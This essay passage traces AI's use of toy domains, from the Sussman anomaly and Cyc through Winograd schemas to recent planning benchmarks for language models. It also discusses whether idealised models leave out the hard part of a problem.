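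The Sussman anomaly contains no deadlock. With $m=3$, $q=0$ and $r=0$, the shortest plan has three moves, and it can be found directly by a simple procedure that moves a block to its final place whenever possible and otherwise puts a block on the table. So the most famous puzzle in the blocks world is one of its easy cases. It was hard for planners like HACKER because of how they divided up the problem. The anomaly still has value, since goals also conflict in practical work such as wiring a house. But researchers had been wrong about what made their standard example hard, and they could discover this only because the example was simple enough for a proof.

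Deadlocks also have counterparts outside the blocks world. Gupta and Nau described John, who lives two miles from a bakery and two miles from a dairy, which are a mile apart. Two separate trips total eight miles, but one trip to both is only five, because going for bread takes him closer to the milk. With twenty errands, each of which makes some of the others more convenient, the best route is hard to find, though John can still get everything done by running the errands in any order.

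Slaney and Thiébaux report in *Selected papers on planning* that by 1996 their programs could plan for ten thousand blocks in a second. On random problems, the plans included extra trips but were on average much closer to the shortest possible length than the factor of two allows. At the problem sizes that others later compared, even clearing the towers and rebuilding them gave plans only about 1.2 times as long as the shortest. Their program for finding the shortest plan could handle up to about 150 blocks.

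They thought that toy domains had fallen into disrepute partly because researchers used them without understanding them. For example, somebody might test a planner on the blocks world, see it succeed, and conclude that it can deal with conflicting goals, when it may only have moved every block to the table. To interpret the result, one needs to know whether the test required a short plan or accepted any plan. The same is true of the later tests of language models.

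### The blocks world as a test for language models

In 2022 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University began publishing PlanBench, a set of planning problems for large language models. The best-known part is a blocks world that has only a few blocks. A program checks the answers, so people don't have to judge whether a plan works or only sounds right.

They also made a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, with the same problems under different names. For example, "pick up" becomes "attack", and an object "craves" another instead of being on it. Only the names change, which makes no difference to a symbolic program such as SHRDLU. A language model, however, has learned from text in which people talk about stacking things, so with the original names it might produce a plausible plan from the words without following the rules.

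The early results suggested that this was happening. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved about a third of the ordinary problems and at most a few per cent of the disguised ones. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview, which wrote out long reasoning before it answered, solved 98 per cent of the ordinary problems and 53 per cent of the disguised ones. Reasoning of this kind seems to have made the difference, but it can require a lot of text. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), the model QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) to solve a disguised problem, substantially more than for an ordinary one.

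PlanBench's blocks-world problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, made new problems with up to 477 blocks, some of which need plans of more than 1,000 steps. They also replaced all the names with random strings. In their figures from May 2026, the models and the best conventional planner solved these numbers of blocks-world problems out of 45:

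| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 29 | 29 |

The conventional planner had 30 minutes and one processor for each problem, while the language models ran on large clusters of specialised chips. Even so, language models have improved enormously since GPT-3.5, and the names now hardly affect the Gemini models' results.

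Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that it often cleared all the blocks to the table and built the towers from scratch. Gupta and Nau had proved that this method is easy, and a specialised program using it would solve all 45 problems almost instantly. Gemini's achievement was to carry it out over hundreds of steps without losing track of a block, which earlier models could not do. Because the test accepted any plan that worked, it did not measure how well Gemini chose between deadlocks.

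Second, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly recognised the blocks world behind the random names from the structure of the rules alone, so it may have remembered how to solve such problems. Better evidence comes from elsewhere in the same study, which covered eight kinds of problem and clearly showed that the ability was not confined to blocks. Gemini never recognised four of the eight, and on those it solved only seven fewer problems with random names than the 141 it had solved with ordinary ones. Across all eight, with ordinary names, it solved 245 problems out of 360 and the conventional planner solved 234, although Gemini did much worse than the planner at some kinds, such as planning routes for planetary rovers.

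Other scores on blocks problems have carried over less well to other tasks. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, had language models translate a problem into PDDL and pass it to a conventional planner. This raised GPT-5.4's score on Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version of the blocks problems, from 33 per cent to 100 per cent. The same combination scored 3 per cent on planning a trip through several cities using only direct flights. Without a planner, Gemini-3-flash scored 97 per cent on Mystery Blocksworld and 98 per cent on the trips.

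GPT-5.4's 33 per cent is hard to interpret. Without help, the model averaged about 28 per cent on four PlanBench tasks, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77. The gap probably reflects how the models were set up, such as how long they reasoned, more than what they could do at their best.

A single score can also combine different abilities. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning problems. Two abilities explained the pattern of right and wrong answers better than one. The first was working out whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second was working out whether a situation can ever be reached and what has to happen on the way. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but hardly the second, and strength in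 one did not make up for weakness in the other. The study did not test the largest models, which may have both abilities.

Newer tests try to allow for some of these problems. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) describes fifty tasks with random object names. Ten of the tasks have no solution, including a blocks-world task whose goal is a tower with each block above the next and the last above the first. A system that always clears the table and starts building would still produce a plan for this task, which would be wrong.

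Planning researchers had similar worries long before language models. Howe and Dahlman (2002), in *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, examined eight assumptions people make when they draw general conclusions from comparing a few planners on a few problems.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which drew far more attention than PlanBench had. They tested reasoning models on the blocks world and three other puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, a game of jumping checkers, and a river crossing in which some people may not be left together. They could make each puzzle harder by adding a disk, a block or a passenger.

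Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, reasoning models did better on middle-sized ones, and both failed every time beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The Apple researchers concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that works in general.

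Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the model Claude Opus as its first author. He pointed out that the Tower of Hanoi with $p$ disks needs $2^p-1$ moves, so 15 disks need 32,767, too many for the models to write out within their limits. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves, they could write one. He also noticed that the river crossings with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, so the researchers had marked models down for failing to solve impossible puzzles. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but he was right that these crossings are impossible.

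In July, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues published a more careful reply, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They repeated the tests and let the models work in stages. The models still began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi with about eight disks, which takes 255 moves, so the length limit was only part of the explanation. But when river crossings had a solution, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs.

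Gupta and Nau's results help to explain why these puzzles are hard to compare by number of pieces. They showed that the Tower of Hanoi is a kind of blocks world, with blocks of different sizes and room for only three stacks. In that version the shortest plan can be exponentially long, but a simple rule gives every move. A model that fails with eight disks has made a mistake in a long, repetitive procedure. In the ordinary blocks world, plans are short and the hard part is choosing which block to move an extra time.

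The Apple study identified a real difficulty: carrying out a long sequence of steps without a mistake. This also matters outside puzzles, for example when a model works for hours on a piece of software. But the point at which performance collapsed was only a measure of the models tested, and it soon shifted. GPT-5, which came out two months after the Apple study, produced a correct 1,729-step plan for running a lift in tests by Corrêa and colleagues.

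### Games without instructions

In all these tests, the model learns the rules before it starts. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of small games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to try a few possible actions to find out what they do and what counts as winning. The designers left out language and specialised knowledge so that a player could not succeed by remembering facts.

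The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that at the launch people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored less than 1 per cent. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified this result, which Zvi Mowshowitz reported in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". On the standard setup Astra scored 70.3 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, as Mowshowitz noted in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka".

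Nearly thirty points of Astra's score therefore depended on the software around the model. We can't tell from these numbers alone whether a model that has become good at the games has also become better at finding its way in an unfamiliar office or laboratory. The same difficulty does exist outside the games, because people who start a new job also have to figure out for themselves what some of the controls do.

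The launch scores also fit poorly with Haugeland's expectation that a micro-world would hide weaknesses that an ordinary conversation would expose. In the spring of 2026, language models could already hold such conversations, including sensible ones about squirtguns and frogs. Their weakness showed up instead in a micro-world of a few coloured squares, with no conversation or trading, where they were still very bad at something almost any person can do.

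## Can common sense be supplied, by hand or by learning?

Minsky and Papert thought that everyday knowledge was large but finite, so people could eventually write it down. Haugeland thought that nobody could draw a useful boundary around it. Both could be right, because a finite body of knowledge might still be impossible to divide into subjects. If the knowledge is only large, writing it down should get easier over time, because each new situation will require fewer new facts. But new situations should keep requiring facts from unexpected places if the knowledge has no usable boundaries.

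In 1984 a group in Texas began to write down common sense. They hoped to fix a weakness in the most successful artificial intelligence programs of the time.

### Programs that failed at their edges

These programs were *expert systems*. To build one, a programmer interviewed specialists in a narrow field and turned their answers into hundreds or thousands of rules. MYCIN, the program that diagnosed blood infections, had a rule that if a bacterium was rod-shaped, did not hold a certain purple dye and grew without oxygen, it might well be *Bacteroides*. The program worked backwards from possible conclusions. To identify a bacterium, it looked for rules that could name one, then prompted the doctor for information about the conditions in those rules.

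Expert systems could be very useful within their fields but go badly wrong outside them. One at the computer manufacturer DEC reportedly saved the company about $40 million a year. MYCIN had facts about bacteria, symptoms and drugs, but none about death. In 1983 McCarthy pointed out that if a doctor entered cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die long before the two weeks were up.

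In another well-known example, a program for diagnosing diseases is given a description of the reddish spots on a rusty car and concludes that the car has measles. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, called such programs "brittle", quoting McCarthy. They were hard to extend beyond their original purpose and usually gave no sign that they had reached their limits. A doctor whose medical knowledge runs out can fall back on more general knowledge, such as that cars don't catch diseases. Lenat and colleagues wanted to give every expert system general knowledge of this kind.

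### What an encyclopedia leaves out

Douglas Lenat had written two programs that made discoveries, one in mathematics and one in several fields, including the design of fleets for a war game. Both did well at first and then stopped producing new ideas. He concluded that a program can learn only things close to the knowledge it already has, so people would have to supply a large foundation by hand. The program could then learn by reading, and eventually by doing experiments. He called the project Cyc, from "encyclopedia".

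Lenat and colleagues began with short encyclopedia articles. They wrote down what each article stated, and then what a reader would already have to know to understand it. The first article was about coke, the fuel people make from coal, and described it as hard, grey and porous. It left out that if you split a piece of coke, each half is still coke, and that people make coke because it is worth more than the coal. The group was surprised by how often the missing knowledge had to do with money and motives.

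They also looked at what connects one sentence to the next. One of their examples, which they got from McCarthy, was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader assumes that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about the death. To explain why he would have heard, the group needed facts like these:

- People publicise what happens to the famous, including their deaths.
- Enemies take an interest in each other's fate.
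- News had travelled regularly between European countries for centuries.
- People pass on news because listeners are curious and speakers like to seem important.

If Napoleon's barber had died on the island that day, nobody would expect Wellington to hear of it. Two short sentences had led the group to facts about newspapers, rivalry and gossip, much as Haugeland's squirtgun example leads to frogs. But Lenat and colleagues expected to reuse these facts for other articles, and they based a forecast on that expectation.

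In the autumn of 1985, an average article needed dozens of new common-sense entries. The group guessed that after the first few thousand articles, this would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles. A one-volume encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles. For the last 27,000, the group would have to write 648,000 new entries if each article needed 24, but only 2,700 if its guess was right.

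This was a direct test of Minsky and Papert's claim that the list "is not endless". Lenat and colleagues wrote that it would be an interesting finding about common sense if the number of new entries did not level off. But the group soon began paying less attention to what the articles stated and more to what they left out. It apparently never published a result for this test.

### A suit of armour

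By 1995 Cyc contained about a million handwritten statements using about 100,000 concepts, and had taken roughly a hundred person-years of work. Lenat (1995) gives examples in *CYC*: people eat only when they are awake; their noses are usually visible, but their hearts are not; and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

All of these have exceptions. A surgeon can see a patient's heart, and nobody can see anyone's nose in total darkness. In a single list of facts, the statements about noses and darkness would contradict each other. Cyc therefore put each statement into one or more *contexts*, collections of statements that share the same assumptions. The statement about noses belongs to a context that assumes healthy people and enough light.

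To use a statement in a different context, the program had to add to it any assumptions that the new context did not share. In a context about camping at night, the statement about noses would become something like "if there is enough light, you can see people's noses", which no longer contradicts the statement about darkness.

Even within a context, most statements held only by default. Cyc originally attached a number to each statement to show how certain it was, but this became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Lenat replaced the numbers with statements such as "A is less likely than B", and the program compared arguments for and against a conclusion.

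In 1995 Cyc had hundreds of specialised contexts, for situations such as a wedding, a camping trip or shopping in a supermarket. Lenat compared them to the plates in a suit of armour. Each plate is small and rigid, and meets its neighbours at a few individually made joints, but the whole suit is strong and flexible. This was close to Minsky and Papert's plan to knit micro-worlds together, on a far larger scale than anyone had tried before. It also avoided part of Haugeland's objection, because Lenat did not assume that the contexts were independent.

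One early version of Cyc inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after somebody melted it. It had a correct rule that bronze is still bronze when it melts, but it applied the rule to the statue as well, because nobody had entered the fact that a statue, unlike the material it is made of, has to keep its shape. People noticed the omission only because the result was absurd.

The number of contexts also grew, to more than 20,000 by 2010, and a trained specialist could need several minutes to decide where a new fact belonged. By then Cyc had over a thousand separate reasoning programs, most of which could handle only one kind of problem. It also had a general one that could in principle work on any problem, but it was so slow that Cyc ran faster without it, so the developers switched it off in 2010. Minsky and Papert had complained about the same problem in the theorem provers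 of the 1960s.

### How much was enough?

Minsky and Papert had guessed in 1970 that less than a million statements would be enough for a powerful intelligence. Cyc's size and Lenat's forecasts give some idea of how that guess held up:

| Date | Forecast or result |
|---|---|
| 1985 | Forecast: an encyclopedia and most of the common sense behind it, in about ten years |
| 1991 | Forecast: about 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, enough for Cyc to learn mainly by reading |
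| 1995 | Result: about 1 million handwritten statements |
| 2001 | Forecast: 100 million by 2007, as many as a typical person has |
| About 2022 | Result: about 30 million statements |

Cyc passed Minsky and Papert's estimate of a million statements by 1995 and later reached thirty times as many, but it never learned to read on its own. Lenat's estimate of how much it needed also kept growing. This is evidence against the figure of a million, but not necessarily against the idea that common sense is finite, since a finite amount could be much larger than anyone guessed.

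Lenat thought, with good reason, that the exact number of statements was unimportant. Cyc listed about a thousand occupations, so a single statement that people in one occupation are unlikely to be in another can replace about a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons". One good rule can therefore add more to a database than a large number of specific statements. Many of Cyc's later statements probably concerned its customers' businesses, not everyday life.

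The customers did get a useful program, but it still worked within a specialist field. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a system that helped the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, find patients for medical studies. A doctor could ask for patients who had bacteria after a "pericardial window", an operation to drain fluid from around the heart, and the system was meant to find them and give the chain of reasoning behind each choice. Geologists had asked LUNAR similar questions about rocks, and they too had a clear subject and a database.

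The Cyc project used about 2,000 person-years and $200 million over four decades, according to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), which quotes an essay by Yuxi Liu. In *Cyc*, Liu judged that the project had failed and that there was no evidence of general intelligence. He also criticised the company's secrecy. Cyc never took part in public tests, and outsiders could see only a small part of the database, so they can't tell whether the facts were wrong, the reasoning was too slow or the whole plan was hopeless. The lack of visible success could also mean that the work was simply unfinished. But Cyc was by far the longest attempt to write common sense down, and there is no sign that it was close to completion.

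Some researchers still think handwritten knowledge is worth having. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) reported on a workshop where more than 50 people discussed what should come after Cyc. They noted that neural networks and other methods had made great progress on many of the jobs Lenat wanted Cyc to do, such as translation and understanding speech. But people can inspect and check a written fact, whereas a language model's knowledge is mostly implicit, and it is hard to guarantee when the model will use it. They proposed an open collection of smaller modules that engineers could combine, with shared rules for contributors.

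One unsolved problem for Chaudhri and colleagues was how to distinguish the meanings of "contains" in "a bottle contains wine" and "wine contains alcohol". They wrote that existing theories had no good way to do this. Winograd would have recognized the problem, but SHRDLU managed with two meanings of the word because its table had so few things on it.

### Learning without choosing a subject

Large language models get their knowledge in a completely different way. During training, a program takes a piece of text, gives a probability to every word that might come next, and then compares this with the word that actually does. (Strictly, it works with word fragments.) If the actual word had probability $p$, the penalty is

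$$-\ln p.$$

The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

In the sentence about leaving a raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet, a model that gives the final word "wet" a probability of 0.01 receives a penalty of about 4.6, while one that gives it 0.5 receives about 0.7. To do better on many such sentences, including new ones, the model needs something that serves the same purpose as facts about rain, coats and bathtubs. Nobody enters these facts or decides whether to file bathtubs under plumbing, washing or wet clothes.

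Winograd chose blocks as his subject, and Lenat chose which contexts to write and where each fact should go. People who train a language model on text of every kind don't have to make these choices. If frogs turn out to matter in a trade, the model was probably trained on text about frogs and about children who want them. Its developers do choose which text to include, and there is far more text about some languages and occupations than others, but they don't have to predict which facts a conversation will need.

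To learn common sense from text, a model would have to learn what people leave out. Lenat pointed out, for example, that nobody bothers to write that you have to be awake to eat. But text contains a lot of indirect evidence for such facts, because writers who leave a fact out still write sentences consistent with it. People in stories wake up and then have breakfast, and witnesses describe a stranger's nose but never the heart, which they can't see.

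Lenat argued that statistics about words could not settle a question such as who "they" refers to in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Many people would have agreed with him a few years earlier, and the question became a famous test.

### The councilmen and the demonstrators

Lenat's sentence is a version of one that Winograd published in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. The grammar stays the same, so a reader has to know something about why a council would refuse a permit.

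In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs, which he called *Winograd schemas*. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", where "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts the test's history.

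The test used only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so simple tricks were useless. For example, a program that always picked the most recently mentioned noun would be right for one sentence in each pair and wrong for the other, and so would average 50 per cent, the same as guessing. People scored about 95 per cent.

Levesque also ruled out pairs that were too easy. One was "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the alternative. SHRDLU's semantic markers could have worked out what "they" referred to, since pills can't be pregnant. In another, a racing car passed a school bus because it was going so fast. A program could get this right just because "racing car" and "fast" often appear together. Good pairs were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour.

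In 2016 six programs entered the only competition, and most of them relied on explicitly represented knowledge. They had been given the facts they needed for the published examples, and on new ones they did no better than chance. The best entry, which used a neural network, scored 58 per cent. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5 per cent on the standard set of 273 sentences, and another reached 90.1 per cent that November. Both models had been trained on large amounts of ordinary text and then on similar pronoun questions.

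Lenat was wrong about what statistics could do, at least for this kind of question. But Kocijan and colleagues, who included several of the people behind the challenge, did not think the models had acquired common sense. Other researchers had found that 37 of the 273 sentences were easy to answer from word associations. In one, a tree falls through a roof and "it" needs repairing, which suggests the roof because people repair roofs more often than trees. Some of the sentences, or the knowledge they tested, may also have been in the training text. When researchers tightened the scoring and the training conditions, the models' results fell.

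Word associations in those 37 sentences don't explain the whole result. A score of 90.1 per cent means about 246 correct answers. Even if the model got all 37 easy ones right, it must have answered about 209 (89 per cent) of the other 236 correctly.

A stronger objection is that the test was narrow. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that clever engineers would find ways to answer this one type of question without any progress on understanding. Each question has a couple of short sentences and two possible answers. Only one schema in the collection involved what one person thinks about another person's beliefs, which was the main difficulty in Janet's offer to Bill. Kocijan and colleagues admitted that they had assumed a machine would need common sense for this task because people do, a mistake similar to the one Dreyfus had made about chess.

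### Somebody finally offers the squirtgun

Haugeland's example is harder to reduce to a choice between two answers. In February 2026 Mark Jason Dominus, who writes The Universe of Discourse, tried it on the language model Claude. He asked Claude to pretend it had access to a blocks world like SHRDLU's. When he asked it to put a block on a pyramid, Claude said it couldn't because the block would fall off the pyramid's pointed top. Dominus then offered to trade a squirtgun for a big red block.

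Claude thanked him but explained that it couldn't accept a squirtgun, and that he couldn't hand one into the blocks world. It said it could add a big red block if he wanted one. Dominus then suggested that his squirtgun could count as Claude's if Claude agreed that the block was his. Claude accepted and joked that it might "threaten uncooperative pyramids into stacking properly".

Dominus was certain that this answer would have satisfied Haugeland in 1985. He thought it was even better than the one Haugeland had imagined, because Claude noticed that the trade made no practical sense and offered a way around the problem. The answer clearly met Haugeland's complaint about missing background, since nobody had to define "trade", "free" or "people", and the joke depends on knowing what squirtguns are for.

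Haugeland's imagined SHRDLU turns the offer down and asks for a frog instead, but Claude did not bargain. It first offered the block for nothing, then accepted the first deal that Dominus proposed. This was reasonable, since Claude could create as many blocks as it liked, but the conversation therefore did not test whether it could work out what a trade was worth.

Claude may also have had all or part of Haugeland's book in its training data, and Dominus mentioned SHRDLU in his instructions, which would have made the connection easier. Recall can't explain everything, because Haugeland's text doesn't contain Claude's answers or the suggestion about designating an owner. Still, this was one informal conversation. A better test would use new objects, limit the number of blocks, mention early that Claude already has one of whatever the user is offering, and be repeated many times.

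Hesse (2025), in *SHRDLU*, tried the reverse and put language models into Winograd's own world. The models received a list of the objects and their positions, much as SHRDLU had, and could use the same basic commands to move the hand. He gave them the inputs from the famous dialogue and scored the replies out of 41:

| System | Score | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording of the original demonstration | 40 | unknown | unknown |
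| Modern translation of SHRDLU's surviving code | 13 | almost nothing | almost none |
| GPT-5 nano | 13 | $0.16 | 24 minutes |
| GPT-5.1 | 32 | $15.69 | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| GPT-5 Pro | 38 | $94.96 | 5 hours 26 minutes |

Hesse ran each system only once and called his scoring "a bit ad-hoc". The surviving code may not be the version that produced the dialogue. But GPT-5 Pro, which wasn't designed for the blocks world, almost matched a demonstration that Winograd had prepared line by line. It took about eight minutes per input, while SHRDLU took seconds on a far smaller computer because a narrow program can leave out everything its subject doesn't require.

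### Errors in odd places

Since then, researchers have looked for easy questions that language models still get wrong. *BrainBench* (2026) has 100 of them, five for each of 20 kinds of trap. One kind depends on a physical fact that the question doesn't mention. For instance, you might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash just down the road. A system that considers only the distance will answer that you should walk, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

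Claude models answered 74 to 80 per cent of the questions correctly, GPT-5.4 models 70 to 74 per cent, and the older GPT-4o models about 40 per cent. The average for the two hardest kinds of question was 40 per cent, but this includes the GPT-4o models, so it is a poor guide to how the best models did. With only 100 questions, a score of 77 per cent has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The test deliberately used traps that models were known to fall into, so a model that fails a quarter of these questions would not fail a quarter of ordinary ones. Newer models have since replaced all those tested.

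High scores on common-sense tests must be interpreted just as carefully. HellaSwag, a popular test, asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of a short text. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers found ungrammatical and misleading choices in it. Models often picked the same answer even when the researchers replaced the text with an irrelevant one, so they can't have been relying on the situation it described. The researchers made a cleaned-up version, GoldenSwag. The survey also cites Davis's review of 139 common-sense tests, which found noisy answers, narrow coverage and unclear ideas of what the tests were supposed to measure.

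Trick questions fool people too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", though they know it was Noah. So a wrong answer to a trick question doesn't show that a person or a model lacks the relevant knowledge, because something else in the question may have been more prominent.

The errors still matter to anyone who relies on a model. Expert systems failed outside a field that their builders could describe, so a doctor would have known not to ask MYCIN about a car. A language model has no such boundary, and it might discuss car washes well at length and then advise someone who wants to wash their car to walk there. McCarthy's complaint that expert systems gave no warning of their limits therefore partly applies to language models, although they cover far more subjects and can sometimes signal uncertainty.

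### Words without a playroom

A child learns about squirtguns by getting wet. Dreyfus thought this kind of experience was essential to common sense, and some people think his objection still applies to language models. Schuering and Schmid argued in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024) that such systems only predict what they should do and don't really know what they are doing. They also mentioned Haugeland's later view that intelligence depends on having a body in a particular situation as well as on processing information.

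However, if somebody can predict what will happen to the melted statue, the wet raincoat and the second squirtgun, even in cases they have never met before, it is hard to say what knowledge they lack about those things. The important question is how well their predictions hold up in such cases. People also learn a good deal of what they know from words. For example, people blind from birth can tell you that bananas are yellow and that purple is closer to blue than to yellow.

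The objection is stronger for actions. No description tells you exactly how tightly to hold a slippery frog. Kocijan and colleagues thought that AI systems were more likely to fail when talking about a pot falling off a counter than about whether machines can be conscious, which people discuss mostly in words. Chaudhri and colleagues noted that robot builders still had to supply everyday knowledge separately for each project. Many language models now also learn from pictures, which give them some information that text leaves out, but neither Dominus's conversation nor Hesse's scored runs tested this. Success at trading for a frog in conversation is only weak evidence of being able to catch one.

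### Boundaries and caring

Language models support Haugeland's central premise, that the facts needed to understand an ordinary remark can come from anywhere. Cyc's builders divided knowledge into thousands of contexts and never produced a program that could hold an ordinary conversation. Language models can hold one, and their developers didn't limit the training to any subject. The comparison isn't fair, since the models used vastly more computing power and may contain divisions that nobody designed, but the result is what one would expect if dividing up knowledge were the problem.

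Minsky and Papert were also partly right, because a language model is a finite collection of numbers. Kocijan and colleagues described models with a hundred billion numbers, trained on half a trillion words. A million statements of ten words each would be ten million words, or 50,000 times less text. But much of the training text is repetitive or unrelated to common sense, so Minsky and Papert's guess was probably off by far less than that. Their bigger mistake was to expect that people would have to write the knowledge down for the machine.

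Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn" comes from his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language". He argued that to follow a story about guilt, folly or self-respect, readers have to care about what sort of person they are. If this is a prediction about what a machine without such cares could say, language models have proved it wrong, unless they do care. They can discuss why a character feels ashamed, and Claude could joke about a squirtgun it had no use for.

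Haugeland could reply that all this comes to the models from the people who wrote the text, who did care. That may be true, but an interpreter relies on other people's concerns too. Haugeland could also say that a fitting answer isn't the same as understanding. But then he is no longer predicting that a machine will fail in conversation, and trials like Dominus's can't count for or against his claim.

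In his later work, Haugeland connected caring with getting things right. When someone who understands a subject gets an impossible result, they try to find out what went wrong and take responsibility for the answer. This version of his claim is easier to test. One could check whether a model that has recommended walking to the car wash identifies the problem before the user does, and whether it then changes its advice. A model could learn to do this reliably because its developers rewarded it for correct answers. Haugeland would presumably still ask whether it minded being wrong, but the advice would be right either way.

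## When does a simplified simulation leave out the hard part?

Physicists use planes without friction and gases whose molecules never collide, and nobody dismisses physics as a study of toys. Engineers can use a false model to predict roughly where a real spring will resonate, so a defender of the blocks world may ask why programmers couldn't learn something about real conversation from an equally false table of blocks. Philosophers of science have a partial answer, because they have long asked why physicists can rely on so many false assumptions.

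Michael Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), complained that philosophers could not agree on what justifies idealisation. He separated three practices:

- In *Galilean* idealisation, a scientist distorts a problem to make it solvable and expects to remove the distortions later.
- In *minimalist* idealisation, the scientist keeps only the factors that make a difference to the result and has no plan to add the rest.
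- In *multiple-models* idealisation, scientists keep several models that contradict one another because each is good for a different purpose.

Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) argue in *Idealization* that each practice has its own justification. Someone who defends the blocks world by pointing to physics therefore has to say which practice they mean. On the Galilean defence, researchers should be able to put the missing parts back. On the minimalist defence, the missing parts should make no difference to how people understand English. Winograd's broken Coke bottle is a counterexample to the minimalist defence, because the speaker's purpose changes what "it" refers to.

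### What a physicist can put back

Ernan McMullin, who described Galilean idealisation in a 1985 paper, discussed Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, which treated the nucleus as if it were infinitely heavy, so that it stayed still while the electron went round it. On this assumption, a constant that fixes the colours of light from ionised helium should be exactly 4 times the constant for hydrogen. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016.

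Bohr then let the nucleus move. For an electron of mass $m$ and a nucleus of mass $M$, this divides the constant by $1 + m/M$. A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and a helium nucleus about 7,294 times, so the ratio becomes

$$4\times\frac{1+1/1836}{1+1/7294}\approx 4.0016.$$

The objection had become support for the model. Any nucleus of finite mass has to move a little, so Bohr did not have to invent the correction to fit Fowler's measurement. McMullin thought that when a model itself suggests a correction that works, this is evidence that the model is roughly true.

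Sometimes, though, leaving out a small factor ruins the answer. In 1752 Jean d'Alembert calculated that a body moving steadily through a fluid with no viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey slow to pour, meets no resistance. Air has very little viscosity, yet cyclists feel its resistance. Ludwig Prandtl explained the discrepancy in 1904. Viscosity matters in a very thin layer of air next to the body, and what happens in that layer changes the flow everywhere behind the body.

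An omission is therefore harmless if a small amount of the omitted factor changes the answer only slightly, and if somebody knows how to calculate the change. Bohr's stationary nucleus meets both conditions. D'Alembert's fluid fails the first, because everything else in the flow depends on what he left out. An omitted factor can even be essential to the thing being modelled. A physicist can leave friction out of a model of the planets, but not out of a model of walking, because walking is impossible without it.

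A speaker's purpose can change how a listener reads the whole sentence, so a programmer can't work out the meaning first and then add a small correction for the purpose. Leaving out purpose is therefore more like ignoring viscosity, as d'Alembert did, than like ignoring the motion of the nucleus, as Bohr did.

It would be too strict, however, to demand that Winograd add back everything the blocks world left out. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that philosophers' standard account of removing idealisations is itself too idealised, and that physicists check their models in several less complete ways. Winograd could easily have designed a partial check, such as deleting one block from SHRDLU's memory while leaving it on the screen, and counting how many sentences the program then misread.

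### Who turned the scene into symbols?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who worked in the MIT laboratory that had produced SHRDLU, thought artificial intelligence had left out its main problem. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), he used the example of a chair. An older program might contain two facts about it, that a person can sit on it and stand on it. These facts are enough to solve a well-known puzzle in which a hungry person has to get bananas that hang out of reach.

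But a camera in that room would record patches of light and dark. To derive the two facts from those patches, a program would have to separate the chair from the wall behind it, ignore the chair's colour, and judge that the chair would hold a person's weight. A researcher had done all this before the program ran. Brooks called this abstraction "the essence of intelligence" and thought the programs had little left to do except search.

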